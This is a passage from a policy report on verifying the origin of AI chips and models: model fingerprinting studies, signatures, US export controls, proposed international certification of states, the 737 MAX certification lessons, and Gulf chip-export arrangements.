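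False matches become a bigger problem as the number of comparisons grows. *Stemma* (2026), which compares several fingerprinting methods, measures how many true relationships each method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a ministry that compared one model with 1,000 unrelated ones would expect about ten false matches. The best match will also be wrong if the true parent is missing from the collection. *DistDNA* (2026) warns about this and says that claims of copied weights or shared ancestry need more evidence than similar replies. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that mistaken attributions could expose legitimate developers to legal accusations, and recommends that people audit the results.

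### The Cisco and VAIL study

Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, applied both kinds of comparison to the same family of models. In its blog post, Cisco presents the study as showing that a model's publisher and country of origin do not reliably predict its technical lineage. In the technical report, Chang and colleagues test the narrower question of whether fingerprints agree with lineage that Nvidia had already documented.

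Nvidia built some models in its Nemotron family from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from its own. All of them have the same publisher and headquarters, so the documents alone show that neither fact reveals the base model in this family. The study did not measure how often the publisher's country differs from the base model's country across models in general.

Cisco used its kit's identity score. VAIL ran fixed text through each model and collected the logits, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token. It then calculated a linear approximation of the model's behaviour from the logits and used the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues (which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions) as the fingerprint. VAIL calls this method behavioural, but it can't work from ordinary replies alone, and many commercial services don't reveal their full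 logits.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers then found its nearest neighbours, meaning the most similar models in a catalogue. They took the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the nearest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They compared Qwen's share of these neighbours with its share of the whole catalogue:

enrichment = Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours ÷ Qwen's share of the catalogue

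A value of 1 means that Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as expected by chance. For the Qwen-based models in VAIL's catalogue, the value is 28.1% ÷ 14.9%, or about 1.89.

| Base of the Nemotron models | Models (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, with range (Cisco) | Models (VAIL) | Qwen share of neighbours, with range (VAIL) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% (7–33%) | 27 | 28.1% (0–54%) |
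| Nvidia's own | 9 | 11.9% (7–33%) | 10 | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% (0–0%) | 9 | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | | *12.0%* | | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from Nvidia's documents. In 100,000 random shuffles of the results among the groups, an ordering this strong almost never appeared. For the Qwen-based models, the 95% confidence interval for enrichment was 1.46 to 2.02 with Cisco's method and 1.53 to 2.24 with VAIL's. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, did not have more Qwen neighbours than expected from the catalogues. The evidence was weaker for the Nemotron family as a whole, because Cisco's interval of 0.99 to 1.56 includes 1.

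However, these are differences between group averages, and an inspector would usually have one model to identify. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen-based models had about three Qwen neighbours out of 15 on average, where chance would give about two. The number ranged from one to five both for the Qwen-based models and for those built on Nvidia's own weights, so an inspector who found three Qwen neighbours could not tell which group the model belonged to. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours.

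The neighbour count may understate what the tools can do, because the closest neighbours of a Qwen-based Nemotron model may be other Qwen-based Nemotron models, which count as Nvidia's. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent might work better. But the study gives no false-match rate for either method, and it says Cisco's scores are not calibrated probabilities.

The models built on Nvidia's own weights had a share of Qwen neighbours that was at chance level in Cisco's comparison of weights but above chance in VAIL's comparison of behaviour. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, so VAIL may have picked up a teacher's influence that left little trace in the weights. If so, the two methods could help to distinguish the base-model test from the teacher test. Chang and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations, such as the different contents of the two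 catalogues. They also note that they used selected catalogues and that several of the models are close variants of one another, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures avoid these statistical problems by establishing something easier. A developer calculates a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

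A valid signature is very strong evidence of who released the weights, provided that the key belongs to the developer and nobody has stolen it, but it gives no evidence of what the developer built them from. The firm in country B could sign its modified copy of country A's model and claim to have trained it from scratch, and the signature would still be valid.

The signature also stops matching if somebody quantizes or fine-tunes the model. The ministry would then know that the file had changed, but not whether the change was trivial. And a signed file on a disk doesn't prove that the server is running that file, just as the dummy servers allegedly used in the Super Micro case didn't show where the real ones were.

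### The former American control on weights

The United States briefly had its own rules on which models its law covered and how much further training turned a model into a new one. In January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list to cover the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls on exports of chips and models.

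Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the entry covered models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporting them to any destination required a licence, with some exceptions. BIS did not think any existing model met the threshold. The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models that took fewer operations to train than the most heavily trained published model.

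The rule also covered models made abroad, through a version of the foreign direct product rule. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), foreign-made weights above the threshold came under American law if a data centre had produced them with advanced chips or computers that were subject to American controls. Fine-tuned and quantized versions counted too. This is in effect a fifth test of origin, based on the hardware used for training. A model that a French developer trained in Norway could have been subject to American law because the chips were Nvidia's.

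In the hard case, the firm in country B published its weights, so the control would not have applied. If the firm had kept them secret, the control would have applied only if its extra training exceeded a limit, which lawyers summarised differently. Mondaq's article says a closed model built from published weights stayed outside the control if the extra training was no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%. The firm's 10^23 operations are well below either limit, but a regulator would have needed its training logs, or a good estimate, to know that.

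Nobody seems to have had to comply with the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the same remote-access rule that tightened the controls on foundries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the remote-access rule a major change, because BIS had previously said that providing computing power was not in itself subject to its regulations.

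The new rule controls the computing used to make models. A licence is required to send covered chips to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. These companies are based in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, or have a parent there. The requirement also applies when someone uses the rented computing to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the firm in country B had a Chinese parent, its rented chips in country C could therefore need an American licence. To enforce this, American officials would want to know who the customer is and how much computing it uses, but they would have no particular reason to ask which base model it started from.

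Other countries mostly have to fit models into older export rules. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kolja Brockmann explains that a model might count as software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, or as technology "required" for one. A model trained to guide a particular missile might fit, but general-purpose models are much harder to classify, and states interpret the terms differently. Material in the public domain is generally exempt. States can also control unlisted models going to certain weapons programmes, or to military users in countries under a UN arms embargo.

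Even where a control clearly applies, enforcing it requires methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics, according to Brockmann, and some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. A country of origin with good export records for chips may therefore have almost none for models.

### What an origin state could certify

In the hard case, country B's government could truthfully certify that a firm under its jurisdiction released a file with a particular hash, that the signing key belongs to the firm, and that the firm has named a certain base model. These modest claims would be useful to the ministry. One of its two engineers could calculate the hash of the company's copy in minutes and check whether it matches the certified one.

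Officials in country B would have to examine the evidence themselves to certify that the named base model is the true one. Cisco's standard seems a sensible minimum. It requires official documentation that names the parent and the method of derivation, verification of saved copies of the model, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Statistical similarity alone is not enough. After seeing the training logs and comparing the weights, officials could reasonably certify that the firm's account was consistent with both. If they had only read the firm's description, they could certify only that the firm had provided one, which the EU already requires some developers to do.

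Country A could add that its developer published the base model and pass on what that developer says about its data. Country C could confirm that the chips were rented. Neither country would know what the finished model contains unless somebody gave it the weights to examine.

A buyer concerned about security may want a certificate that a model contains nothing from a particular country, but no state could honestly issue one based on fingerprints. A fingerprint can only identify ancestors that are in the catalogue, and heavy further training can hide even those. The state would need complete records of the model's training from the first random weights onward, and a list of every model that generated training data. A fully cooperative developer might provide these, but the state would still have to trust that the developer had left nothing out.

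Any certificate would also cover only the file that the officials examined, so the company or the ministry would have to document later changes. It would not cover how the company runs the model. Chang and colleagues point out that a foreign publisher may have no continuing access to an open model on local servers. If the ministry fears that foreigners could read its prompts or switch the model off, it should check who operates the servers and controls the updates. Its own government is better placed to find this out than country B's.

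## The argument for relying on the origin state

The government of country B could tell the ministry useful facts about a model, and the American government could do the same for an H200. Whether the ministry can accept these facts and skip its own checks depends on five premises.

1. The origin state has legal power over the firm that made the chip or model.
2. It can see facts about the item that the destination state can't see.
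3. It has the staff, skill and money to check them.
4. It will truthfully report what it finds.
5. The destination state can notice when the checks have failed, and can respond.

If all five premises hold, the ministry can reasonably accept the origin state's answer to the question that state checked, without repeating the check. The first four premises make a true report likely, and the fifth limits the damage if the report is false. The argument doesn't cover questions the origin state didn't check. It also doesn't show that the origin state is the best party to ask, since a private laboratory with the same access might do better.

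The argument relies on all five premises, and a ministry that was 90% confident in each, and treated them as independent, would be only 59% confident in all five. Origin states differ greatly in whether they have enough inspectors (the third premise) and a reason to be candid (the fourth). Whether the other three hold depends more on whether the item is a chip or a model, and on what has happened to it since it was made.

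### Power over the maker

The first premise mostly holds for new chips, because Nvidia and TSMC are subject to the laws of the United States and Taiwan. But a state's power over a chip's maker does not give it power over later owners, such as a reseller with a warehouse in a third country.

Every model developer is also under some government's authority, but governments don't always use that authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an American executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report training above a compute threshold. A later order revoked it in January 2025. In the UK, the AI Security Institute evaluates models before release only if their developers agree. An origin state could therefore have full authority over a developer but no law requiring the developer to keep the records the ministry wants.

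Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its home government can still question the developer about the training, but the government can't recall the copies and has no power over foreign firms that modify them.

### What the origin state can see

The best evidence for the second premise is that chip production is concentrated in a few firms, so a handful of governments can reach the design and production records of most advanced accelerators. A firm is also likely to open its files more readily to its own regulator than to foreign inspectors. If the ministry took an accelerator apart, it could learn a lot about that chip but not how many others the factory had made or who had ordered them.

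This advantage may not last. Ansari argues that concentrated manufacturing makes it practical to build controls into chips, but that this period is ending. One such control is a meter that counts the chip's calculations, which could give the origin state some idea of how its chips are used after sale. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips.

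For now, the origin state knows less about its chips after each resale. Suppose Nvidia sells 16,000 accelerators to a distributor, which sells 10,000 to the ministry's company and 6,000 to a reseller that exports half of them. The US government can learn about the first sale from Nvidia. To follow the rest, it needs the distributor's books, then the reseller's, then those of a foreign firm that has never dealt with Nvidia. The factory records still show which type of chip left the plant under each serial number, but not whether anyone has tampered with the chip since. The ministry is now better placed than the origin state to check where the chips are. Export controls depend on somebody being able to verify the end use and detect diversion through third countries, but as Ansari notes, the controls don't provide the means to do either.

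The difference in access is greatest for a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers. The ministry sees only the model's answers, while the developer's government could in principle inspect the weights, the training data and the logs. In practice, it may see only what the developer reports. Ansari writes that American, British and EU regulators have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical way to verify them.

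Cloud companies' billing records could help, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that trains in its own data centre wouldn't appear in any of them. Software has also distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested this against developers who try to disguise their work.

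When a model's weights are open, the origin state loses most of its advantage. The ministry can download the same file as the developer's government and run the same tests on it. The origin state can still provide the model's history, including its training data, its base model and any safety tests before release. But once the ministry's company fine-tunes its copy, the company knows more about the model than either government.

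### Noticing a false report

The ministry can at least examine a chip. It could send a few accelerators to a laboratory to measure their speed and perhaps find signs of tampering. Responding to a bad result would be harder. Production is concentrated, which supports the second premise but weakens the fifth, because a ministry that stops trusting one origin state's reports may have few other places to buy comparable chips.

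With a model, the main difficulty is noticing the problem. A false account of its training may have no visible effect on everyday use. Spying on the origin state might not help either. Harack and colleagues explain that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn about one another's chips and power supplies, but can't reliably learn in detail what the computers are doing. If the ministry discovered a problem, it could probably switch to another open model fairly cheaply, though this wouldn't undo any harm from the first one.

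The exporting state also depends on the importer. Harack and colleagues think that agreements to transfer chips are limited mainly by whether the receiving state can credibly show that it won't use them against the sender's interests, and they expect better verification tools to help only marginally. The United States would therefore depend on the ministry's government for information about how the chips are used, just as the ministry depends on the United States for information about what they are, which gives even a small importer some bargaining power.

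### Certifying states instead of firms

A single ministry has little influence over an origin state that does its checks carelessly, but many importers acting together might have more. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a form of jurisdictional certification in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states instead of firms. The scheme would cover civilian AI, but not systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

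1. States agree on minimum standards, initially for general-purpose models that are capable enough to threaten public safety.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law. One version would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for the firms that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips.
3. The IAIO assesses whether each state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. It would probably look at results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force does this when it assesses how well states prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, using a list of 11 outcomes.
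4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states. They also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to those states.

The ministry's data centre has 10,000 accelerators, so it would need a licence from its own government. Its operator would have to account for the data-centre chips it had bought from manufacturers. The destination state would therefore have to meet the same standards as the states that supply it.

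Certification would mainly support the first and third premises. The ministry would know that an outside body, the IAIO, had examined the origin state's laws and its ability to enforce them, but not the ministry's chips or model. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could also track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would help the ministry more directly, but they make this function optional.

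The import ban requires a test of origin. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified state. Suppose a model is trained in an uncertified state, a firm in a certified state fine-tunes it, and a carmaker uses the fine-tuned model to design a part. To apply the ban, customs officers would have to know where the original model was trained, and they couldn't learn that by inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and expect export control frameworks will have to evolve.

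The chip ban looks easier to enforce than a ban on models, because chips are physical and come from few firms. Certification wouldn't guarantee a supply of chips, though, because an exporting state could still refuse to export them for other reasons.

#### How this differs from a bilateral arrangement

In a bilateral arrangement, such as the one between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, two governments negotiate their own terms and can tailor the checks to a particular data centre, though the government with the scarcer goods will probably have more say. Bilateral arrangements also become laborious as more states join. If each of 20 states assessed all the others, they would make 380 assessments, whereas the IAIO would make 20. A small importer could use IAIO assessments that it couldn't afford to make itself, but it couldn't expect the common standard to cover all its particular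 concerns.

#### What would enforce it

The IAIO's members, rather than the IAIO itself, would enforce the standards through their own trade laws, much as states do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their aviation industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses states against ICAO's standards and can ban a state's airlines from operating in the United States if that state falls short. Similarly, a state without an IAIO certificate would lose access to certified states' chips and to their markets for AI products.

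States are often reluctant to impose trade restrictions, because each would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate, so states would enforce the restrictions by default. They concede that this could make the scheme fragile, because if a few key markets left, other states might stop enforcing the restrictions too.

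Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set up the IAIO and let the trade rules encourage others to join. Alternatively, a club of aligned states would be more willing to share information, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate. Trager and colleagues think the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on aviation or nuclear energy, which may make agreement harder.

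### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have long relied on the origin state, which they call the state of design. For a Boeing aircraft, this is the United States, where the FAA certifies the design. Other authorities then validate the FAA's certificate, often with a much lighter review. States also recognise other kinds of certificates. According to Trager and colleagues, for example, Chinese law accepts a foreign state's certificate that an individual aircraft is airworthy if that state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards.

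The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 under an agreement with the United States. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its team concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out, new difficulties in meeting the rules, and differences between European and American requirements. The team closely examined the new engines, for example, but nobody had adequately drawn its attention to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

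Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) explains that the aircraft's MCAS software relied on a single sensor. If that sensor malfunctioned, the software could repeatedly push the nose down, and in both accidents the pilots eventually lost control.

The FAA had also delegated, authorising a unit within Boeing to approve a large share of the certification work on its behalf. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later reviewed the process. Its report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concludes that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The certification documents hadn't kept up with changes to MCAS during development. Information about MCAS had also been removed from the draft pilot manual,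 so the FAA board that assessed pilot training wasn't fully aware of it. The panel thought staff shortages at the FAA may have contributed, and it heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

EASA was therefore relying on an agency that relied on the manufacturer. The first premise held, because the FAA had legal power over Boeing, but the second held only in principle. The FAA could have obtained the facts about MCAS but didn't know enough to ask for them. EASA chose what to examine largely based on what others said was new, so it could not easily discover what they had left out. The ministry would run the same risk if it tested only the features that a model's developer listed as important.

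The fifth premise held only after two crashes. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did.

#### What regulators changed

EASA then reassessed the original safety analysis from scratch, according to Aviation Today's *European Commission Questions EASA Review 737 MAX Return Service Nears* (2021). About 20 experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months. The review found a risk that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated that risk. In some simulator tests, EASA's pilots also got different results from those in Boeing's documents.

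Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said the agency had run its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us." This was nearly true, though EASA discloses that it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

In January 2021, Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been getting less involved in reviewing FAA-approved projects, but had now stopped this trend. Infobae's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears* (2021) reports that the closer reviews would also apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. Ky had already predicted in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019) that authorities around the world would probably want a second opinion. Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports that he also warned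 that greater scrutiny would delay certification. But EASA still relied on the FAA to some extent, and it went on validating new versions of the 737 MAX that the FAA was responsible for certifying.

Aviation's safety record suggests that this was reasonable. The chair of the review panel said that airliners had averaged only one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Delegation can't fully explain that record, but it is at least compatible with a very safe industry.

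AI is probably a harder case than aircraft. The FAA and EASA both wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe, and Americans fly on Boeing aircraft too. An exporter of chips may not care about the same things as the buyer. Plane crashes are also obvious, while nobody may ever notice a hidden function in a chip or an undisclosed base model. And the ministry has two engineers, not 20 experts. It could still learn from EASA's mistake by choosing some of the spot checks itself instead of working only from the origin state's list.

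### Objections from dependence, sovereignty and mismatched aims

A government may not want to rely on a foreign rival, which could lie about its products or threaten to withhold its reports during a dispute. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of an elevator company. He said that an inspection sign from the building's owner might be less credible. An origin state that vouches for one of its most valuable companies is in a similar position to the owner.

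The importer already depends on its rival for the chips, and a state willing to sabotage them could do so whether or not anybody accepted its certificates. But the ministry might stop looking for sabotage if it has a reassuring certificate. Relying on the origin state seems more acceptable for claims that the ministry can spot-check, such as a chip's speed or a file's hash, than for a claim that a chip has no hidden functions. To guard against being cut off from the records later, the ministry could insist on receiving them when it buys the chips.

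The IAIO would reduce this dependence but not remove it, because some safety standards may be based on technical secrets that the leading states won't share. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommends without giving its technical reasons, though they expect such a recommendation to be less persuasive. Other members would then still be relying on a leading state's word.

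The sovereignty objection is that a government shouldn't let another state decide what is safe within its borders. This objection is strong against automatic acceptance but weaker against recognition, which leaves the decision with the importing state. EASA had validated the FAA's certificate but was still able to ground the aircraft before the FAA did. The IAIO would likewise let each state choose how to put the common standards into law and enforce them with its own regulators.

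But a legal right to refuse a certificate is less useful to a state that depends on the imports. The EU has bargaining power because it is a huge market for aircraft, whereas a small country that rejected an American chip certificate might go without chips. The IAIO's trade restrictions would put similar pressure on states that didn't want to join. Its board might also reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. This could persuade those states to take part, but it would give importers less say over the standards they had to meet.

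The objection that the origin state's aims may differ from the ministry's is harder to answer. An origin state that checks chips only to enforce its export controls could be competent and completely honest and still not have looked for the tampering that worries the ministry.

The two governments can agree in advance which questions the checks should answer. This should work where their interests overlap. Both want to know that the serial numbers are genuine, for example, so the exporting state could share the results of a check it needed to make anyway. A search for hidden functions would mostly benefit the importing state, and the exporting state would have little reason to pay for it or publicise the results. The importing state could offer something in return, such as access to its data centres for end-use checks.

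Common standards could also help, particularly for safety tests that every member wants. But the IAIO would mostly set standards for how states regulate AI, so a certified origin state might never have looked for the kind of tampering that worries the ministry. If nobody can persuade the origin state to look for it, the ministry has to find another checker or accept not knowing whether it happened.

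### A state that buys from both sides

If the ministry's company buys both American and Chinese chips and runs models from both countries, no single origin state can account for the whole data centre.

| Item | Whose records would help | What might remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | The United States for design, Taiwan for manufacture | Whether anyone tampered with it after it left the factory |
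| Huawei Ascend 910B | China for design, perhaps Taiwan for the die | Who ordered the die, and under what description |
| Unmodified Qwen model | China | What went into the training data |
| Nvidia's AceReason | The United States for the last stage of training, China for the base and teacher models | Whether the two countries' records are consistent |

The ministry would probably receive records in different formats and to different standards. For AceReason, it would need both governments to cooperate, but either might not want to help verify a product that partly came from the other.

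Rivalry might also help the ministry, because American researchers have a reason to look for flaws in Chinese models and Chinese researchers have a reason to look for flaws in American chips. Their work could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the fifth premise requires. But either side could exaggerate, so the ministry should give more weight to findings that an independent laboratory can reproduce, such as TechInsights' discovery of the TSMC die.

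Jurisdictional certification could force this buyer to choose between American chips and Chinese AI. If the IAIO certified the United States but not China, the ministry's state would have to stop importing Chinese AI to keep its own certificate. If it refused, it could lose access to American chips. If two rival clubs had similar rules, the state might have to choose between them.

Trager and colleagues note that a global regime could exist alongside clubs with stricter standards. The mixed buyer would do better under this arrangement if both the United States and China met the global minimum and neither club required its members to boycott the other. It could then keep buying from both, but it would still need staff who could spot discrepancies between the two countries' records.

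## What governments have agreed or required so far

The International AI Organization is still a proposal. The United States has reached understandings with some of the states that buy its chips and imposed rules on others. Most of these arrangements are meant to establish where the chips are and who uses them. American officials can't learn that from factory records, so they rely on the destination state or on companies there. The ministry, by contrast, wants to rely on the United States for facts about its chips.

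### Named recipients in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), it included a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt site. The White House said at the time that the UAE had promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. These commitments didn't change American export law.

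In July 2026, BIS changed the law to move the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and into A:5, a group of trusted partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Buyers in A:5 countries can usually receive advanced chips without a licence, but BIS limited that benefit in the UAE to a list of named recipients. A shipment can go without a licence only if every end user and the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) are on the list.

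The list includes the UAE's government agencies and armed forces, but not its state-owned corporations. It also includes two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Another Emirati company, MGX, is not on the list, but BIS intends to favourably review applications involving it.

If the ministry's company were in Dubai and not on the list, its supplier would still need a licence to send it 10,000 accelerators. The company could apply to join the list. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's compliance record along with American security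 and foreign policy interests.

Approving recipients in advance saves work because BIS vets each company once instead of before every shipment, but it also gives officials less information. BIS expects the whole package, which covers many goods besides chips, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, and each of those applications would have included a new description of the buyer and its purpose. The published list wouldn't help an inspector much either, because BIS marked the address entries for G42 and Core42 "reserved." The condition covers only the final recipient and the end users, so a reseller in the middle of the chain needn't be on the list. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the servers disappeared at about that point in the chain.

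BIS gives several reasons for trusting the UAE. Some concern verification. The UAE has its own trade controls, and a BIS export control officer posted there works with local authorities to watch for diversion. BIS also cites the UAE's support for a recent American military operation and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Military support and investment may be good reasons to favour an ally, but they don't help verify how many servers are in Abu Dhabi.

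Companies do much of the daily compliance work. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have already built compliance programmes to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and it expects the US government to want similar programmes from others.

If a recipient breaks the rules, BIS can act against it under the ordinary export regulations, because being on the list doesn't exempt it from the controls on end uses and end users. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice, and they will have to apply to keep it if they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define what that means. Becoming American would put the two companies more firmly under American law, which may matter more to BIS than another inspection would, but it wouldn't provide any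 new information about the chips.

### Saudi Arabia

The public terms of the Saudi arrangement are less detailed. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a strategic partnership on AI, and the Commerce Department authorised exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. G42 received the same allowance. In its announcement, the department said that both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but it didn't explain what they must report or who checks the reports.

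Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, so American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there. BIS now presumes that it will approve such licences for D:1 and D:4 destinations and for the UAE, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States extends comparable treatment to other Gulf states, in which case Saudi Arabia's Humain might be on a similar list.

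### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, press reports described a draft American rule that would have based the conditions of a sale on the number of chips. Larger orders would have involved site visits and assurances from the buyer's government. That government would have had to vouch for the buyer's promises, so American officials could have held it responsible if the chips went missing.

BIS did not adopt this scheme. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis. He was speaking about any replacement, not this draft in particular, but the rule BIS issued in November sorts buyers mainly by country and ownership and doesn't require assurances from their governments.

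### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

BIS reviews each application case by case. The National Law Review reports that it considers American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's application could therefore suffer because Malaysian customs officers do their job badly, which the company can do little about. This resembles jurisdictional certification in that an outsider assesses a state's whole system, but here a single state assesses how well other states help enforce its own controls.

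An unlisted Emirati company or a Saudi company gets a presumption of approval, while a Singaporean company gets only a case-by-case review. Yet before November, exporters generally needed no licence to ship to Singapore. This ranking seems unlikely to reflect only the quality of each country's controls.

The licence requirement doesn't apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files a monthly report. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the product name, stock-keeping number, control classification, processing performance, quantity and date.

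The report gives BIS a useful record of the sale. If an American cloud company imported 10,000 accelerators into Malaysia, BIS would know within weeks which product it had bought and how many. But the report doesn't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector who found 10,000 accelerators of the right type couldn't use it to tell whether they were the same ones. It also covers only the sale, so it wouldn't show if the chips were moved six months later.

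### Data centres and their customers

The same rule requires a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese and other restricted companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. If the ministry's 10,000 accelerators were H200s, the operator would exceed that limit before it had rented 8% of them to Chinese companies. BIS counts linked data centres together, so two connected sites that each rented 400 H200s to such companies would also exceed it.

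BIS relies on exporters and data centres to identify the customers. The data centre checks whether people or firms in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. The exporter must obtain information about those checks and be able to produce it. The control also covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies or, according to Holland & Knight, supply models to them. The data centre may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are.

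Lawyers disagree about what happens if a data centre won't answer. Holland & Knight say BIS will presume the exporter knows about the prohibited use, which triggers the licence requirement. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman call the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. A cautious exporter would presumably hold the shipment in either case.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that installed its chips for local customers needs American permission if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. The exporter must warn the operator of this when selling the chips. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one could face restrictions on future exports.

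BIS also said that an older control had always covered data centres where a barred company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advised companies that had read the older control more narrowly to disclose their violations.

An exemption covers computing used only in commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The exporter must file information with BIS, and systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The exemption depends on verifying how the computing is used, which is the hardest of the four questions. An operator could confirm a customer's registered owner from company records, but telling a large recommender from another kind of model may require access to the customer's code or logs.

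The destination state has no formal role in these checks. A false ownership statement could pass from customer to operator to exporter to BIS without any government having examined it. The ministry could demand the records from the operator under domestic law, and perhaps compare them with local company registers that BIS can't easily search.

### Singapore offers access and asks for help

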